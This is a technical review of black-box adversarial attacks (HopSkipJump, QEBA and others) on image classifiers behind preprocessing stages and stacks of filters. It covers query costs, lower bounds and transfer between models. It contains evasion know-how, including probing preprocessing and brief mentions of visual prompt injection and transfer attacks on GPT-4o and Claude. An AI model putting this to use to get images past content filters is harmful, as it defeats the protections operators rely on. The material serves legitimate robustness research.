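Suppose a system accepts pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 by 224. The crop discards a border 16 pixels wide, which contains 15,360 of the 65,536 pixels, or 23%.

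If an attack changes every pixel value by about the same amount, 23% of its squared ℓ2 distance lies in the border and has no effect. The total distance is then √(65,536/50,176) = 256/224 = 1.14 times the distance needed, so the predicted loss is 14%.

Because the border doesn't affect the classifier's answers, the border parts of HopSkipJump's random probes cancel out in its estimate, but only gradually. Much of the random border pattern remains after a few thousand queries.

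Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They ran the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump with and without a target label, and QEBA only with one. Each attack had 5,000 queries per image, and the results are mean ℓ2 distances over 1,000 images, measured on the uploaded image before processing. The crop raised the untargeted distance from 3.6 to 4.2 for HopSkipJump, from 4.6 to 5.3 for the Boundary Attack and from 5.7 to 6.5 for Sign-OPT, increases of 14% to 17% that are close to the prediction.

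### Resizing, rounding and compression

The table gives their results for other stages. "Unaware" attacks ignore the preprocessing, and "aware" attacks account for it. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower values discard more detail.

| Preprocessing stage | HopSkipJump, untargeted: unaware | Aware | QEBA, targeted: unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
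| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Bicubic resize, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 91.2 | 23.8 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 5.0 | 3.9 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |

All these figures use the best of several settings for each attack and stage. With its default settings, HopSkipJump reached a distance of 28.5 against nearest-neighbour resizing, which matches the paper's headline claim that preprocessing makes attacks up to seven times less effective. Tuning reduces the distance to 16.5 and the loss of effectiveness to a factor of 4.6.

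Default settings also did badly against 8-bit quantisation, with a distance of 29.1 compared with 5.0 after tuning. This fits the earlier calculation that HopSkipJump's recommended probes are too small to survive rounding. An operator who tests a filter with an untuned attack could therefore wrongly conclude that ordinary 8-bit image files protect the classifier, when adjusting a setting removes that protection.

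### Distance at a fixed budget

Resizing makes the unaware attack worse in total ℓ2 distance but not in average change per value. The same change to every value produces an ℓ2 distance 4.57 times larger on a 1,024-pixel upload than on a 224-pixel one, which is almost exactly the measured loss. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of values gives a typical change of 2.4 intensity levels per value, both for the unaware attack on the resized system and for the attack on the bare classifier. Quantisation and JPEG leave the number of pixels unchanged, so their effect on unaware attacks does not depend on which measure is used.

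By the earlier formula for a flat boundary, an attack with few probes per dimension reaches a distance proportional to √(d/B), where d is the number of values and B is the number of probes. The larger upload has 21 times as many values, so the attack would need 21 times as many probes to reach the same distance, not 4.6 times as many, even though the distance ratio is 4.6.

In practice, more queries may never make up for ignoring the preprocessing stage. Sitawarin and colleagues ran targeted QEBA with budgets from 500 to 50,000 queries, and its distance levelled off after about 10,000. Against nearest-neighbour resizing, the attack that ignored preprocessing had a distance 4.5 to 4.8 times that of the attack that accounted for it, at every budget. For JPEG at quality 60, the ratio grew from 1.1 at 500 queries to 2.5 beyond 10,000.

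### What an attacker gains by knowing the stage

An attacker who knows that the system crops or resizes images can run the ordinary search on images of the size the classifier receives, then look for the closest full-size upload that the system would turn into the result. This method does not work for quantisation or JPEG compression, so Sitawarin and colleagues favoured changes that survive those steps. Against cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, HopSkipJump and QEBA both reached distances within 3% of those they reached on the classifier alone.

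For large uploads, knowing the preprocessing stage mattered more than choosing the best attack. Against nearest-neighbour resizing, Sign-OPT, the weakest of the three untargeted attacks, reached a distance of 5.8 when it was aware of the stage, while the best unaware attack reached 16.5. Against the crop, however, unaware HopSkipJump did better than aware Sign-OPT, with distances of 4.2 and 5.8. Awareness brought similar gains for targeted QEBA on two newer networks, reducing the distance from 134.2 to 32.3 on an EfficientNetV2 behind a resizing stage and from 95.9 to 48.1 on a DeiT III transformer behind JPEG.

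Bilinear resizing keeps some of its effect even when the attacker knows about it, because it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones. If the four weights are equal, raising the average by one level means raising all four pixels by one level, which is an ℓ2 distance of 2 instead of 1. The measured distance of 6.0 is 1.7 times the bare classifier's 3.6, within the range this averaging allows.

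With 4-bit quantisation and JPEG, the aware HopSkipJump needed a smaller change than with no preprocessing. Rounding may explain part of this. If a stage rounds to 16 evenly spaced levels, an intensity of 93 becomes 85 and 94 becomes 102, so a change of one level in the upload becomes a change of 17 levels at the classifier. Rounding removes most of an unaware attack's small changes, but an aware attack can look for values close to a rounding threshold.

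Compression may also move the decision boundary closer to the picture. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that compression shrinks the region around a picture in which the label stays correct. In one test on CIFAR-100, a simple gradient-based attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary pictures and 8.5% on JPEG-compressed ones. Their attacker has full access to the gradient and changes the picture after compression, which someone uploading a file cannot do, so the experiment supports this explanation only indirectly.

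### The cost of finding out

Sitawarin and colleagues also measured how many queries an outsider needs to identify the preprocessing from labels alone. They used publicly hosted ImageNet classifiers with published settings so they could check the answers.

| What the attacker has to identify | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels, and the method | 632 |
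| Resizing, from a short list of common sizes and methods | 49 |
| Size of a central crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |

The number of queries needed to identify a preprocessing stage depends heavily on what the attacker can assume. Starting from a short list of common resizing choices saves more than 90% of the queries, but the attacker cannot identify a stage that is not on the list. The method also relies on the stage processing the same picture the same way every time. Sitawarin and colleagues give query counts only for single stages, though they expect that an attacker could identify several one after another.

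Vision-language models took more queries. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered the input size and other image settings of several models, including the commercial GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, both since superseded. A full run took 48,000 queries, though they report that the effect is already visible with about a sixth as many. Using the recovered settings in a transfer attack modestly raised its targeted success rate, from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. They add that their method may fail if a system crops images according to content or resizes them at random.

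### Resizing as a weakness

Resizing can also help the attacker. In an image-scaling attack, someone hides a small picture inside a large one so that it appears only after shrinking. *Adversarial Preprocessing* attributes this to how downsampling interacts with convolution, the weighted averaging that resizing applies to neighbouring pixels. If the averaging covers too few pixels, a small share of the large image's pixels determines the entire resized image.

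Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined this weakness with decision-based attacks. Their attack hides a small adversarial change, rather than a whole picture, in the pixels that count most. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 672 by 672 pixels, which the system shrank to 224 by 224 for a ResNet-50. To compare pictures of different sizes, they divided the ℓ2 distance by the scaling ratio, here 3, so their figures are on a different scale from those of Sitawarin and colleagues.

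| Target and HopSkipJump version | Scaled distance, 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1.78 | 0.94 |
| Resizing, unaware | 1.42 | 0.82 |
| Resizing, aware | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Resizing with median filter, not adapted to the filter | 6.01 | 2.31 |
| Resizing with median filter, adapted | 1.24 | 0.68 |

The first two rows agree with the calculation above. When distance is scaled for picture size, an unaware attack does about as well against the whole system as against the classifier alone. The aware attack does much better than the unaware attack does in either case, and reaches a smaller scaled distance with 10,000 queries than the unaware attack does with 20,000. In a similar test on face photographs, increasing the upload from 672 to 1,120 pixels reduced the aware attack's scaled distance after 10,000 queries from 1.73 to 1.03. A service that accepts very large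 pictures therefore gives an attacker more room to hide a change.

Gao and colleagues then tested five defences designed to stop image-scaling attacks. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, severely slowed the attack until the team adapted the attack to it. Three detectors look for traces of a hidden picture, but the adversarial changes were too small to detect. The fifth defence, which replaces each pixel with one picked at random from its neighbourhood, remained effective. On average, it gives every pixel in the neighbourhood equal influence, so the attack has no especially influential pixels in which to hide a change.

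### Tests on newer systems

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that preprocessing disrupts attacks that ignore it, but none of it repeats the measurements of query counts for decision-based attacks. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) applied JPEG compression to finished adversarial images from four attacks that use confidence scores. Between 1.3% and 18.7% of the images remained fully effective. The compression was not part of the system during these attacks' searches. If it were part of a system under decision-based attack, every answer the attack received would reflect the compression, as it does with rounding.

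Two papers on AI agents that operate computers from screenshots show that preprocessing can greatly change an attack's success rate, though their attacks are not decision-based. In *MissClick* (2026), JPEG compression or blurring reduced an untargeted attack's success rate from about 75% to below 21% on one model. The paper warns that this result does not show how well attacks would work if they took the preprocessing into account. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tested such an attack. Under JPEG compression at quality 75, it succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the version that ignored compression.

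JPEG compression had already gone through the same cycle. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), one group presented it as a very effective defence, and another then bypassed it by including the compression in the attack's calculations.

Image-scaling attacks may matter less for systems that shrink pictures only slightly. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tested text hidden in 512-pixel pictures on four vision-language models. The attacks depended on strong shrinking, and succeeded at most 10.7% of the time when the pictures were reduced only to 224 or 336 pixels.

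Preprocessing can also introduce errors. In *VisualJevBench* (2026), simple stages such as JPEG compression, resizing and median filtering stopped between 17.77% and 28.00% of otherwise successful score-based attacks. Median filtering stopped the most, but it also turned 13.89% of the model's correct answers in one task into wrong ones.

### Once per system or once per picture?

An attacker needs to identify a fixed preprocessing stage only once per system, because every later attack on that system can use the result. If identification takes I queries and each attack takes Q, attacking n pictures takes I + nQ queries. With I = 632 and Q = 5,000, one picture takes 5,632 queries, and 100 pictures take an average of 5,006 each. Even for a single picture, the extra 13% is small compared with what an attack that ignores preprocessing loses to heavy resizing. If the operator changes the stage,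 the attacker must identify it again, but this takes only a few dozen to a few hundred queries if the new stage is a common one.

Attackers must make some of the queries anew for each image. The table shows results for targeted QEBA against combined preprocessing stages. The brackets give the typical change per pixel value, in intensity levels out of 255.

| Preprocessing stages | Unaware | Aware |
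|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 (13) | – |
| Resize 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, 8-bit quantisation | 122.4 (18) | 97.9 (14) |
| Resize 512 to 224, 6-bit quantisation | 89.8 (26) | 49.0 (14) |
| Resize 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG at quality 60 | 283.1 (41) | 153.7 (22) |

Measured per value, the aware attack needs a change nearly as small as on the bare classifier in the first two combinations, but 1.8 times as large with JPEG. Neural-network compression also kept much of its effect. Making QEBA aware of one such compressor reduced its distance only from 78.6 to 75.8. Better attacks may close these gaps, since the aware versions were the first of their kind for most of these stages.

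If the preprocessing is a fixed crop or a simple resize, an attacker needs to make almost all of the extra queries only once. Averaging, strong compression and combinations of stages can require extra queries for every picture. Deliberately random preprocessing raises a separate problem because the same upload may get different answers.

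## Does requiring several filters to accept multiply the number of queries?

Requiring several filters to accept does not generally multiply the number of queries. The query counts for the separate filters multiply when an attacker guesses blindly, but decision-based attacks start from an image that every filter already accepts. For these attacks, theory suggests a total closer to the sum of the separate counts than to their product. Extra filters can also increase the size of the smallest successful change, sometimes beyond the allowed perturbation size, so that no attack within the limit can succeed.

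A stack of K filters accepts a picture only if every filter accepts it. Its accept region is therefore the intersection of the filters' accept regions A₁, …, A_K, and its reject region is the union of their reject regions. Experiments on such stacks are scarce, so most of the numbers below are calculated from results for single classifiers.

### Blind guessing and accepted starting pictures

Suppose three filters each independently accept 1% of random pictures. A random picture passes all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, so an attacker guessing at random needs a million guesses on average, compared with 100 for one filter.

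A decision-based attack doesn't need to search for a starting image if the attacker already has a picture that all the filters accept, such as a photograph published on the gardening site. The binary search from that picture towards the original takes as many queries as it would with one filter, because each query returns a single answer for the whole stack.

An accepted picture also lets the attacker study the filters separately. If each filter looks at a different third of the picture, and each third has 100 possible versions, the attacker can keep two thirds of an accepted picture unchanged and try all 100 versions of the remaining third. The other two filters keep accepting, so the stack accepts exactly when the third filter does. Doing this for each third takes 300 queries and finds the closest acceptable combination out of a million. Without an accepted picture, the attacker might have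 to try all one million combinations, because a refusal does not show which third is wrong.

Real filters usually examine the whole image, so a change that gets past one may cause another to reject the image. The number of extra queries the attacker needs depends on how the filters' decision boundaries lie relative to one another.

### How far away the closest accepted picture is

Adding a filter can only remove pictures from the accept region, so the smallest successful perturbation cannot shrink. It stays the same if the new filter also accepts the picture that was previously closest to the original.

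Suppose two filters have flat boundaries, each at distance 1 from the original image, and their normals differ by an angle φ. The closest image that passes both lies where the boundaries meet, in the direction halfway between the normals. This direction is φ/2 from each normal, so it reaches both boundaries at distance 1/cos(φ/2). The table also shows the probability that the stack accepts a small random step from this meeting point, (180° − φ)/360°.

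| Angle between normals | Smallest successful distance | Random step accepted | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 60° | 1.15 | 33% | 0.92 bits |
| 90° | 1.41 | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 120° | 2.00 | 17% | 0.65 bits |
| 150° | 3.86 | 8% | 0.41 bits |

At 180° the two filters require opposite changes, so no picture passes both. An attack that may change the picture by at most 2 can succeed at 90° but not at 150°, however many queries it makes.

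When the boundaries are at different distances, the nearer one may not affect the smallest perturbation. Suppose the first filter's boundary is 3 units away, the second's is 1 unit away, and the angle between their normals is 60°. The closest picture that passes the first filter is 3 units along the first normal. This picture is also 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 units along the second normal, so the second filter accepts it too.

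If K filters have boundaries at right angles to one another, all at distance 1, the smallest distance at which every filter accepts is √K, which is 1.73 for three filters and 3.16 for ten. Right angles are a natural reference case because two independent random directions in 150,528 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Filters that respond to similar features would have normals closer together, so the smallest distance would grow less.

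### Probing at a corner

About half of all small random steps from the boundary of a single filter succeed, so each answer gives one bit of information. Where K perpendicular boundaries meet, a step succeeds only if it lands on the correct side of all of them, which has probability 2^−K. Each answer therefore gives 0.81 bits with two filters and 0.54 with three.

HopSkipJump can still estimate a useful direction at such a corner. If all K boundaries are equally far from the original, the direction it needs is the sum of their normals. The earlier calculation for a flat boundary extends to this case, with HopSkipJump's correction for unbalanced answers. Let p = 2^−K be the share of accepted probes and let each probe have d standard Gaussian entries:

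1. Accepted probes have an average component of √(2/π) along every normal. After the correction, B probes add up to about 2Bp√(2/π) along each normal, or 2Bp√(2K/π) along the wanted direction.
2. The parts perpendicular to all the normals add up to a length of about 2√(p(1 − p)Bd).
3. Dividing the second length by the first gives the tangent of the angle, so the cosine is about

1 / √(1 + [(2^K − 1)/K] · πd/(2B)).

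For K = 1, this is the earlier formula. For larger K, the attack needs (2^K − 1)/K times as many probes as for K = 1 to reach the same cosine.

This factor eventually grows exponentially, but the attack can avoid it by probing where only one filter's boundary is nearby instead of at the corner. It estimates that boundary's normal with B probes, does the same for each of the other filters, and adds the K estimates. The random parts and the useful part grow in the same proportion, so the sum is as accurate as a single estimate from B probes. The attack therefore needs K times as many probes as it would for one filter.

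| Perpendicular filters | Smallest distance | Random step accepted at the corner | Information per answer | Probes at the corner, relative to one filter | Probes at separate places, relative to one filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 bit | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 25% | 0.81 bits | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 12.5% | 0.54 bits | 2.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 3.1% | 0.20 bits | 6.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 102 | 10 |

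The last two columns assume that the attack must come within the same multiple of the smallest distance for every K, and that smallest distance grows with K. If the allowed distance stays fixed, the number of queries rises faster. For d = 150,528 and a boundary at distance 1, an attack that averages its probes gets past one filter at a distance of 10 with about 2,400 queries. Getting past three perpendicular filters at the same distance takes about 21,900 queries if it probes at separate places, or 17,100 if it probes at the corner, which is seven to nine times as many. If the query counts for the three filters multiplied, the total would be nearly 14 billion.

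The increase is much steeper when the allowed distance is only slightly above the minimum. At a distance of 2, where the minimum is 1.73, three filters take 27 times as many separate probes as one filter. These figures exclude binary searches and the queries needed to find good places to probe.

Most of the time, only one filter's boundary is close enough to affect the answers an attack receives. At an ℓ2 distance of 10, HopSkipJump's recommended probes have a length of 0.000066, and only about a four-hundredth of that typically lies along the normal to any one boundary. A second boundary would therefore have to be within about 0.0000002 of the current image to affect the answers, or within about 0.002 if the probes were long enough to survive 8-bit rounding.

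### Zigzagging between two filters

An attack still can't easily avoid corners altogether, because the closest accepted picture often lies on one. In an example where each picture has two values, a and b, the original is at (0, 0). One filter accepts where a ≥ 1 and the other where b ≥ 1, so the closest picture that both accept is at the corner (1, 1).

Suppose HopSkipJump starts at the boundary point (1, 5) and always estimates the normal perfectly. Its first step goes to (6.10, 5). The line back to the original meets the second filter's boundary first, at (1.22, 1). The next step goes up to (1.22, 2.12), and the line back meets the first filter's boundary at (1, 1.73), which is farther from the original than (1.22, 1).

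| Iteration | Distance, first filter alone | Distance, both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| Smallest possible | 1.00 | 1.41 |

After five iterations, the attack on one filter is within 1% of the minimum distance. The attack on both filters has not improved on its first iteration, which was 12% above the minimum. Its zigzag narrows only as the steps shrink, in proportion to 1/√t. An attack that added the two normals would move towards the corner without zigzagging, but HopSkipJump uses only the normal at its current point.

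The convergence theorems for OPT and Sign-OPT do not cover corners either, because they limit how quickly the slope of g(θ) may change. If each filter keeps accepting once a picture has crossed its boundary, the stack's distance in direction θ is the largest of the separate distances:

g(θ) = max(g₁(θ), …, g_K(θ)).

The slope of the largest distance among the filters can jump where a different filter becomes the one with that distance. The attacks may still work there, but the theorems no longer guarantee that they converge.

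### Filters with convex accept regions

If every filter has a convex accept region, so does the stack. When two pictures pass all the filters, each filter also accepts every picture on the line between them. Theorems about convex accept regions therefore apply to the whole stack.

The earlier bound for this case was about D⁵ queries, where D is the number of dimensions. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) reduced it to about D², ignoring logarithmic factors. Its method minimises any convex function, including the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, D² is about 9.4 million, leaving out constants.

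The method uses a rejected picture to find a plane that separates that picture from the accept region. It starts from points well inside the accept region and uses binary search to measure how far the region extends in the rejected picture's direction. It gets the plane's tilt by comparing these distances as the starting point moves along each coordinate. One plane takes about n queries, and about n planes are enough to narrow the search to a near-optimal picture.

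The number of filters does not appear in this bound, but adding filters can increase the bound by making the accept region thinner. The method needs a starting picture surrounded by a ball of accepted pictures with radius r. If R is the radius of a ball that contains the whole region, the number of queries grows with a power of log(R/r). Suppose that one filter accepts a ≥ 1 and another accepts a ≤ 1 + w, which leaves a slab of width w. Making w a thousand times smaller adds only a modest number of queries. If w = 0, the slab contains no ball, so the guarantee no longer applies.

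A second linear filter can also raise the general upper bound on queries from roughly n to roughly n². With one linear filter, the reject region is convex too, and the simple search along the axes needs at most 36,864 queries in the earlier ℓ1 example. With two, the reject region is a union of two half-spaces, which is generally not convex, so the lower bound no longer applies in general. An attacker who knows there are only two flat boundaries could do better by estimating each normal separately.

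#### A stack with as many filters as dimensions

Vempala (2026) proved in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* that some convex accept regions require at least on the order of n²/log² n queries, even when the algorithm makes random choices.

The hard region is itself a stack of n filters. Each computes a weighted sum of the picture's values and accepts if the result lies between two limits. The weights are random, and those of the first n − 1 filters are hidden from the attacker. The region these n − 1 filters accept is very long in one direction, and the last filter cuts it off at one of two lengths, one three times the other. To tell which, the attacker has to find the long direction, which is perpendicular to the weight vectors of all n − 1 hidden filters.

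The proof tracks which weights remain possible after each answer. Because the filters are independent, the probability of the remaining combinations is a product with one factor for each hidden filter. Vempala shows that this product typically must fall to about e^(−c·n²/log n), for some constant c, before the attacker can locate the long direction. An answer that distinguishes at most 2n + 1 cases can reduce the logarithm of the probability by only about log n on average. Dividing n²/log n by log n gives the bound.

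The filters' acceptance probabilities multiply, but the number of queries depends on the logarithms of those probabilities, which add. Finding one unknown direction takes about n queries, so n filters take about n² queries rather than nⁿ. The bound holds even if each refusal identifies the first hidden filter that was violated.

Vempala's task is to find how far the accept region extends in a given direction, which differs from finding the accepted picture closest to an original. The two goals are nearly the same when the original is very far from the region, but the theorem does not directly cover perturbation sizes.

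Some of these guarantees may not hold when queries must be image files. *The Precision of Query Points as a Resource* gives an algorithm that learns all the flat boundaries in such a stack in polynomial time, but its queries may need more precise values than 8-bit image files can store.

### Filters with convex reject regions

Reject regions combine less conveniently, because a union of convex regions may not be convex. Let the original be (0, 0) again. One filter rejects every picture with |a| < δ, and the other rejects every picture with |b| < δ. Each reject region is a convex strip, but their union is a cross, which is not convex.

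The search along the axes tests (C, 0), (−C, 0), (0, C) and (0, −C). Each picture has one value of zero, so the stack rejects all four however large C is. At C = 100δ, the search would wrongly indicate that the stack accepts nothing within an ℓ1 distance of 100δ, although it accepts (δ, δ) at a distance of 2δ.

Other attacks handle the cross easily. RayS finds (δ, δ) with its first pattern, which changes every value by the same amount. A random direction also works unless it lies exactly along an axis. A direction 45° from an axis reaches the accept region at an ℓ2 distance of 1.41δ, and one 10° from an axis reaches it at 5.76δ.

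The cross also splits the accept region into four separate pieces, and K such filters split it into 2^K. If the strips are not centred on the original, the pieces lie at different distances from it, and an attack that stays in one piece may miss the closest one. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues write in *Classifier Evasion* that an efficient search of disconnected regions "seems impossible to achieve" in general, because a separate piece could lie arbitrarily close to the original. They make an exception when the attacker can exploit the classifier's structure.

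The strips are such a case. Each filter depends on only one value, so an attacker who knows this can start from an accepted picture and vary one value at a time, using two binary searches per filter to find both edges of its strip. Ten filters create 1,024 pieces, but 20 binary searches are enough to find the closest piece.

### Lower bounds for independently trained filters

The counting bound of Głuch and Urbanke extends to stacks if the definition of success stays the same for every target. Suppose an attack succeeds if its rule for changing pictures gets at least 10% of a set of rejected test pictures accepted. Any rule that does this against the stack also gets at least 10% past each filter, because the stack accepts only pictures that pass every filter.

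Let P_i be the largest probability with which any fixed rule succeeds against filter i, taken over the random training of that filter. If the filters are trained independently, a fixed rule succeeds against all K with a probability of at most P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K. With κ as the permitted failure probability, the counting bound becomes

q ≥ log₂(1/P₁) + … + log₂(1/P_K) − log₂(1/(1 − κ)).

The last term is only 0.01 for κ = 1%. If the best fixed rule has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding against each filter, the bound is 20 queries for one filter and 60 for three, rather than 20³ = 8,000.

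The same reasoning applies to flat boundaries with independent random normals. With three normals, the minimum of 31,237 queries given earlier for a cosine of 0.5 triples to 93,711.

If the filters are not independent, the guarantee is weaker. The bound for the strongest filter still holds, because a rule's chance of success against the whole stack is no higher than its chance against any one filter. Filters that share training pictures or started from the same pretrained network may add little to that bound. The sum of the filters' bounds is also small when each bound is small, as it is when the bounds come from the accuracy of typical photograph classifiers.

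This derivation requires a fixed definition of success. Głuch and Urbanke instead set the threshold at half of what full knowledge could achieve, so it changes with the target. If full knowledge would get 80% of the pictures past one filter but only 10% past the stack, the attack would need 40% against the filter and only 5% against the stack. A rule could meet the 5% threshold without meeting the 40% one, so the separate bounds would no longer add.

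### When an extra filter makes the search easier

Searching a stack can take fewer queries than searching one of its filters alone. One such filter is the dented filter from the worst case for ℓ2 distance, whose boundary lies at distance R from the original except where a flat cut brings it to R/2. For d = 150,528, finding a point within a factor of two of the smallest distance could take over 10^9,403 queries on this filter alone.

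Now we add a second filter that has a flat boundary exactly along the cut and accepts only pictures beyond it. The first filter accepts all of these too, so the stack gives the same answers as the second filter alone. The smallest successful distance is still R/2, but the attacker can now detect the direction of the cut from far away and come within a factor of two with about 79,000 averaged probes. The stack's boundary is therefore much easier to search than the first filter's, even though the stack accepts fewer pictures.

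This is consistent with the counting bound, which is about 31,000 queries for both the dented filter and the stack. Searching the dented filter takes far more queries because most of its answers give little information, and adding the second filter removes that difficulty.

A new boundary would line up with a hidden dent only by bad luck. If the second filter had a flat boundary at distance R in some other direction, the stack would again give the same answers as the second filter alone. The stack would be just as easy to search, but the smallest successful distance would double from R/2 to R. An attack limited to changes smaller than R would then always fail.

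### The nearest experiments

Research on combined filters goes back at least to *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013), but measurements on stacks of image filters are hard to find. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the defence closest in design, BUZz (Buffer Zones). BUZz uses several classifiers, each of which applies its own secret, fixed transformation to the image, and marks the image as adversarial unless they all agree on a label.

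Requiring every filter to accept also affects ordinary users, and the designers of BUZz noted a large drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures. If each filter wrongly refuses 2% of acceptable pictures, independently of the others, three filters together refuse 5.9% and ten refuse 18.3%. The attackers in the BUZz evaluations had access to both the training data and the system's answers, so the results would not isolate the number of queries needed by a search that uses labels alone.

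*Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024) tests HopSkipJump against a system of two models. The first finds a handwritten number in a picture, and the second reads it. HopSkipJump produced the reading the attacker wanted, but only with changes too obvious to count as adversarial. The paper's own attack, which uses a surrogate for the second model only, succeeded in 80% of its 20 attempts, compared with 25% for an existing method that averages over random crops.

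Collado and Stangl's system passes one model's output to the next, whereas the filters in a stack all judge the same picture. They also left the query cost of their attack to future work and gave no HopSkipJump results for either model alone. Their experiment shows that a second model can hinder a standard attack, but not whether it adds to the number of queries or multiplies it.

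## Do stacked filters miss the same images?

Filters in a stack usually miss some of the same images, so adding one more removes fewer errors than its own miss rate suggests. An image made to fool one model often fools another, especially if the two have similar designs. Even when images made to fool one filter rarely fool the others, an attacker who takes every filter into account can often find a small change to an image that fools them all.

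### What independence is worth

Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of a set of unwanted images. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the images that got past the first, so only 1% get past both. In general, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each filter and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the share is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. The second filter still misses only 10% of all unwanted images, but it misses 55% of those that the first one missed.

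Adding more filters may not help much. For example, a correlation of 0.5 would arise if all the filters gave the same verdict on half of the images and erred independently on the other half. They would then all miss the same 5% of unwanted images, and adding more similar filters would not catch them.

Miss rates like these apply to a fixed set of images. An attacker searches for images that every filter misses, so two filters with independent errors on ordinary uploads may still share weaknesses.

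### Why one image can fool two models

Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial image made for one model to fool another. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) treats high transfer as a sign that an attack exploits a general weakness rather than a quirk of one model.

In the earlier example, two flat boundaries lie 3 units and 1 unit from the image, with normals 60° apart. The smallest change that fools the farther filter also fools the nearer one. But the smallest change that fools the nearer filter doesn't transfer to the farther one, because it moves the image only 0.5 units towards that boundary. Transfer can therefore be much stronger in one direction than in the other. It depends on the size of the change and on how much the two models' decisions depend on the same patterns in the image.

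*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) names architecture, training objective and training data as influences on transfer. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) tested transfer when all three were the same. They trained a second copy of each of eight networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked one copy with full access to its gradient. The resulting images fooled the other copy 85.7% to 100% of the time. Training the same design twice therefore gives a filter stack very little independence.

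### Transfer between different networks

Mahmood and colleagues also measured transfer between networks of different designs. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks labelled correctly, ran three attacks on one network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.062, and measured how often the altered images fooled the other network. They recorded the highest rate among the three attacks. The table gives some of their ImageNet results. BiT networks are convolutional and, like the vision transformers (ViT) in the table, were first trained on a larger image collection.

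| Images made for | Fooled ViT-L-16 | Fooled BiT-M-R152x4 | Fooled ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89.1% | 27.4% | 40.1% |
| BiT-M-R50 | 8.4% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

Transfer was high within the transformer and ResNet families and much lower between families. The exception was the two BiT networks, which had a transfer rate of only 24.9% despite their similar design. The low rates between BiT and ViT suggest that shared training data alone doesn't produce strong transfer. Input size also mattered. Images made for ViT-L-16 at 224 pixels fooled the 512-pixel version 64.5% of the time.

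Later attacks transfer much better between families. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. Most of them used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, which is almost the same limit as above. The attacks in the next table made no queries to the target.

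| Attack on ResNet-50 | Error rate of VGG-16 | Error rate of ViT | Error rate of Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM: small steps along the gradient's signs | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM: the same with momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF: seeks changes that still work when slightly altered | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS: adds random transformations and perturbations | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

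The surrogate is the same in every row, but the error rate on ViT rises from 7.5% to 90.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's low rates to overfitting, meaning that the attack exploits details specific to the surrogate. A low transfer rate therefore depends on the attack as much as on the two networks, and a designer who chose a convolutional filter and a transformer because of the 2021 figures would have overestimated their independence.

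Images that fool several models are more likely to fool another one. Attacking four convolutional networks together with MI-FGSM, instead of ResNet-50 alone, raised the error rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin Transformer. An image that has passed four similar filters may therefore be more likely than usual to pass a fifth.

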